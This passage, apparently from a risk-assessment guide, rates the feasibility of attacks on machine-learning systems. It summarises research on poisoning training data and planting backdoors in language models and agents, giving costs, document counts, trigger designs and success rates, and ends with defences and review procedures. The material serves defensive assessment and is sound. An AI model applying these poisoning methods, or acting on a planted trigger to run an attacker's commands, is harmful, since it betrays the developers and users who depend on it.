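The estimated difficulty of an attack can change a lot in a few years, as it has for poisoning. In most of the older papers that Grosse and colleagues reviewed, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, although less than 3% was enough in a few. In a dataset of 400 million images, 10% is 40 million, far more than an outsider could plausibly replace.

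*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to replace some of the images in a training dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can take it over and put a different picture at the old address. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of faces. Newly released datasets can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were available for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

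Poisoning a share of the training data this small can be enough for an attack to work. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model mislabeled a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second version of the attack, a safety filter marked a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

An assessor might give this attack about 5 points on the vehicle standard's scale: up to a week of work (1), a proficient attacker (3), public information, an easy window (1) and standard equipment. That is High feasibility, but Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. The one suspicious domain they found in an older dataset belonged to a speculator who was showing an advertisement. In the chain A × C × S, this is evidence that the preconditions are easy to meet, but only weak evidence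 of how many people want to meet them.

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran a larger experiment on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random word fragments. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

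The attack didn't work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Altering 10% of that data would have taken about 60,000 times as much text as those 250 documents contained.

If poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training set, the attacker's work stays the same as training sets grow, while the places to plant a document multiply. An assessor who thinks in percentages would instead expect poisoning to get harder. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

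### From planted text to a working backdoor

The study's main backdoor makes the model output gibberish, which is a nuisance. A real attacker would also need to get the documents into the training set, and the backdoor would have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers put the documents in directly and didn't test whether the backdoor survives that later training. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

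In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that getting content into the training set was always the main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on somebody else's web page would get that far. They sampled about 180,000 pages from Common Crawl and ran simulated comments through the text extraction and filters of a published training set:

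| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. The number may be too high, because most of the loss comes from pages without a comment section, which an attacker can skip with almost no effort. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with a comment section would need about 6,300 comments. But the researchers didn't post on real sites, where spam protection and moderators would stop some comments.

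Evidence conflicts on whether later training removes the effects of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues planted text in training data that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoned text that made up 0.1% of the training data raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points, but fine-tuning on clean data reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

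Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor worked much more often in their largest model than in their smallest. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With a poisoning rate of 0.1% and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, it worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest.

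| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Prompts on which the largest model produced the command |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 (0.1%) | File path containing a company's name | 92.7% |
| About 500,000 (0.1%) | Rare string of characters | 10.5% |
| 2,500 (0.0005%) | Rare string of characters | 1.4% |

A prompt counts here if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The last row comes from a single training run, and results varied a lot between runs. One run with 500,000 documents and the rare string reached 20%.

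The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Later training easily removes a slight preference between two brands, but Hu and colleagues taught a fixed response to a specific trigger. The wording of the poison also mattered, since documents that stated the rule as a fact led to the 92.7%, while sample conversations that demonstrated it led to 3.2%. Neither study used a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones, so an assessor can't rely on later training to remove poison, or assume that bigger models are more exposed.

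The document counts matter more for a rating. At Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to plant 500,000 documents through comments. On present evidence, planting a harmful backdoor that works reliably takes far more effort than planting one that produces gibberish. That could change, because Hu and colleagues didn't test the file-path trigger, by far the more effective one, with fewer documents.

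An attacker who supplies the model does not need to use the web. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested backdoored agents that a developer then trained further on clean data. That training cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in another. Nearly half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tuned somebody else's model.

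The near-zero rating for poisoning in Raff and colleagues' grid is now too low for a company that trains a language model on web text, at least for nuisance attacks. A bank that trains a credit model on its own records can keep the rating, because attackers can't reach its data by any of these routes.

### Time and skill from AI agents

Hu and colleagues had a language model draw up 10,000 technical topics and dozens of writing styles, then write half a million documents, each combining a topic with a style. A few years earlier, producing that much varied text would have taken a large staff. The researchers still came up with the idea of stating the rule as a fact, so here AI replaced labour more than expertise.

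Attacks on ordinary software are also becoming easier outside the laboratory. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previews a speech in which the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributed the danger to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than to new kinds of attack. As of 3 November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but "none of the weaknesses being exploited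 are new or novel".

These reports don't single out attacks on machine learning. They do suggest that, of the five effort factors, time and expertise are the first to doubt, because an agent can supply both. It can't make a secret public or get anyone past a guard. If time and expertise both fell to 0 for the first attacker with the printed glasses, the total would drop from 25 to 15, which is Medium. For any attack with those two factors at 0 and standard equipment, knowledge and the window of opportunity can total at most 21, which is Low, so the attack could not be rated Very Low however well the owner guards the model.

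An agent that saves an expert even one week can raise a rating from Low to High, because the standard's time scale jumps after one month.

Cheaper attempts also affect A, the chance that somebody tries. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that attackers will keep the same goals but pursue them with more speed, scale and efficiency. For the attacker in the earlier example, who gains $100 from each success, cutting the cost of an attempt from $1 to 10 cents lowers the break-even success rate from 1% to 0.1%, so targets that were not worth attacking before become worthwhile.

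### Events that call for a new rating

Breier and Hou name three events that should reopen a decision about vehicle hardware: a change in the design or in the attackers under consideration, a new secret or access decision that the hardware has to protect, and the publication of an attack on the same family of components. The owner causes the first two and can build them into its procedures. The third happens elsewhere, so somebody has to watch for it as long as the product is supported.

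For machine learning, the list could look like this:

| Event | What it may change | Ratings to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner or a supplier releases a model's parameters | Knowledge becomes public | Any that relied on a secret model, including models fine-tuned from the released one |
| Somebody publishes a method or tool | Time and expertise fall | The same attack on every similar system |
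| The company adds a source of training data or reference text | More people can alter what the model learns or reads | Poisoning and prompt injection |
| More people or programs can use the model | The window widens and the group of attackers grows | Evasion and model stealing |
| An intruder gets into the company's systems | Anything the intruder could copy may now be public | Any that relied on those files |
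| Attacks in general get cheaper | Time falls and attempts rise | Those within a few points of the next band |

The last event has no obvious date, but a company can use the date of an official warning. In December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A company could respond to such a statement by reviewing its low ratings within a month. The company also needs a fixed review date, because a leak may go unnoticed.

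### Recording the assumption behind a low rating

A new rating is quick to produce if the old one came with its reasons. Here is a possible entry for the face-recognition gate:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack and rating | Printed glasses, 25 points, Very low |
| Assumption | No outsider has the parameters or a good surrogate |
| Evidence | Access logs for the model file, and a test in which glasses designed on a surrogate failed |
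| Rating if the assumption fails | Medium if the parameters leak, High if someone publishes a working design |
| Events to watch for | A breach, a release by the maker, a published attack on the same model |
| Responsible person and next review | A name and a date |

The fourth line shows which ratings could easily change. The glasses attack moves up two bands if the secret gets out, but an attack that scores 40 because it also takes years and custom-built equipment could lose its 11 points for secrecy and stay at Very Low.

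The evidence needed to support a low rating can depend on how much harm the attack could do. Breier and Hou regard any low rating as a claim that the hardware resists the attack, "whether or not anyone has checked it". They accept a reasoned argument where the harm is negligible, or where it is moderate and confined to one vehicle. They want test results where the harm is major or severe and the attack would also expose other vehicles or defeat a check that other protections rely on. For cases in between, they accept a summary of somebody else's evaluation, unless a comparable attack has already been published. Until the required evidence is available, the assessor rates the attack as if the hardware offered no resistance. By the same logic, a model that one supplier provides to a thousand customers should need test results in cases where a single firm's internal model might not.

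A description of a defence doesn't count as evidence under these rules. Breier and Hou cite an error check meant to protect an encryption chip from laser attacks. The check could catch a single flipped bit, but the laser usually flipped several neighbouring bits at once.

### When a defence earns a lower rating

Reviews can also lower a feasibility rating. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted a check that compares each downloaded picture with a digital fingerprint of the original, so a picture swapped by an attacker no longer matches. But by August 2022, about 183 million of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset's release, and none of the changes the researchers looked at seemed malicious. A strict check would discard every changed picture, so some users may leave it off. An assessor therefore has to find out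 whether the company's own download used the check.

Other defences take less work. Wikipedia publishes its snapshots on a known schedule and copies the articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can time an edit to land just before the copy. The edit then stays in the snapshot even if a moderator removes it from the article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them. Developers could block attacks made through comments by removing comments from web pages before training.

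Some defences stop one kind of data poisoning but not another. Graf and colleagues tested having a language model rewrite web text before a developer trains on it. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A developer that rewrites its data could justify a lower likelihood rating for the 250-document backdoor, but hardly for propaganda.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method. This advantage helps only if the defender knows what to look for. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of ability, against 58.3% for the clean model, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before it runs them, which works whatever the trigger is.

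Defences also depend on assumptions. For example, Google's protection for Gmail's file-type model depends on a key staying secret, so assessors should rate the attack again if the key leaks, just as they should if the model leaks.
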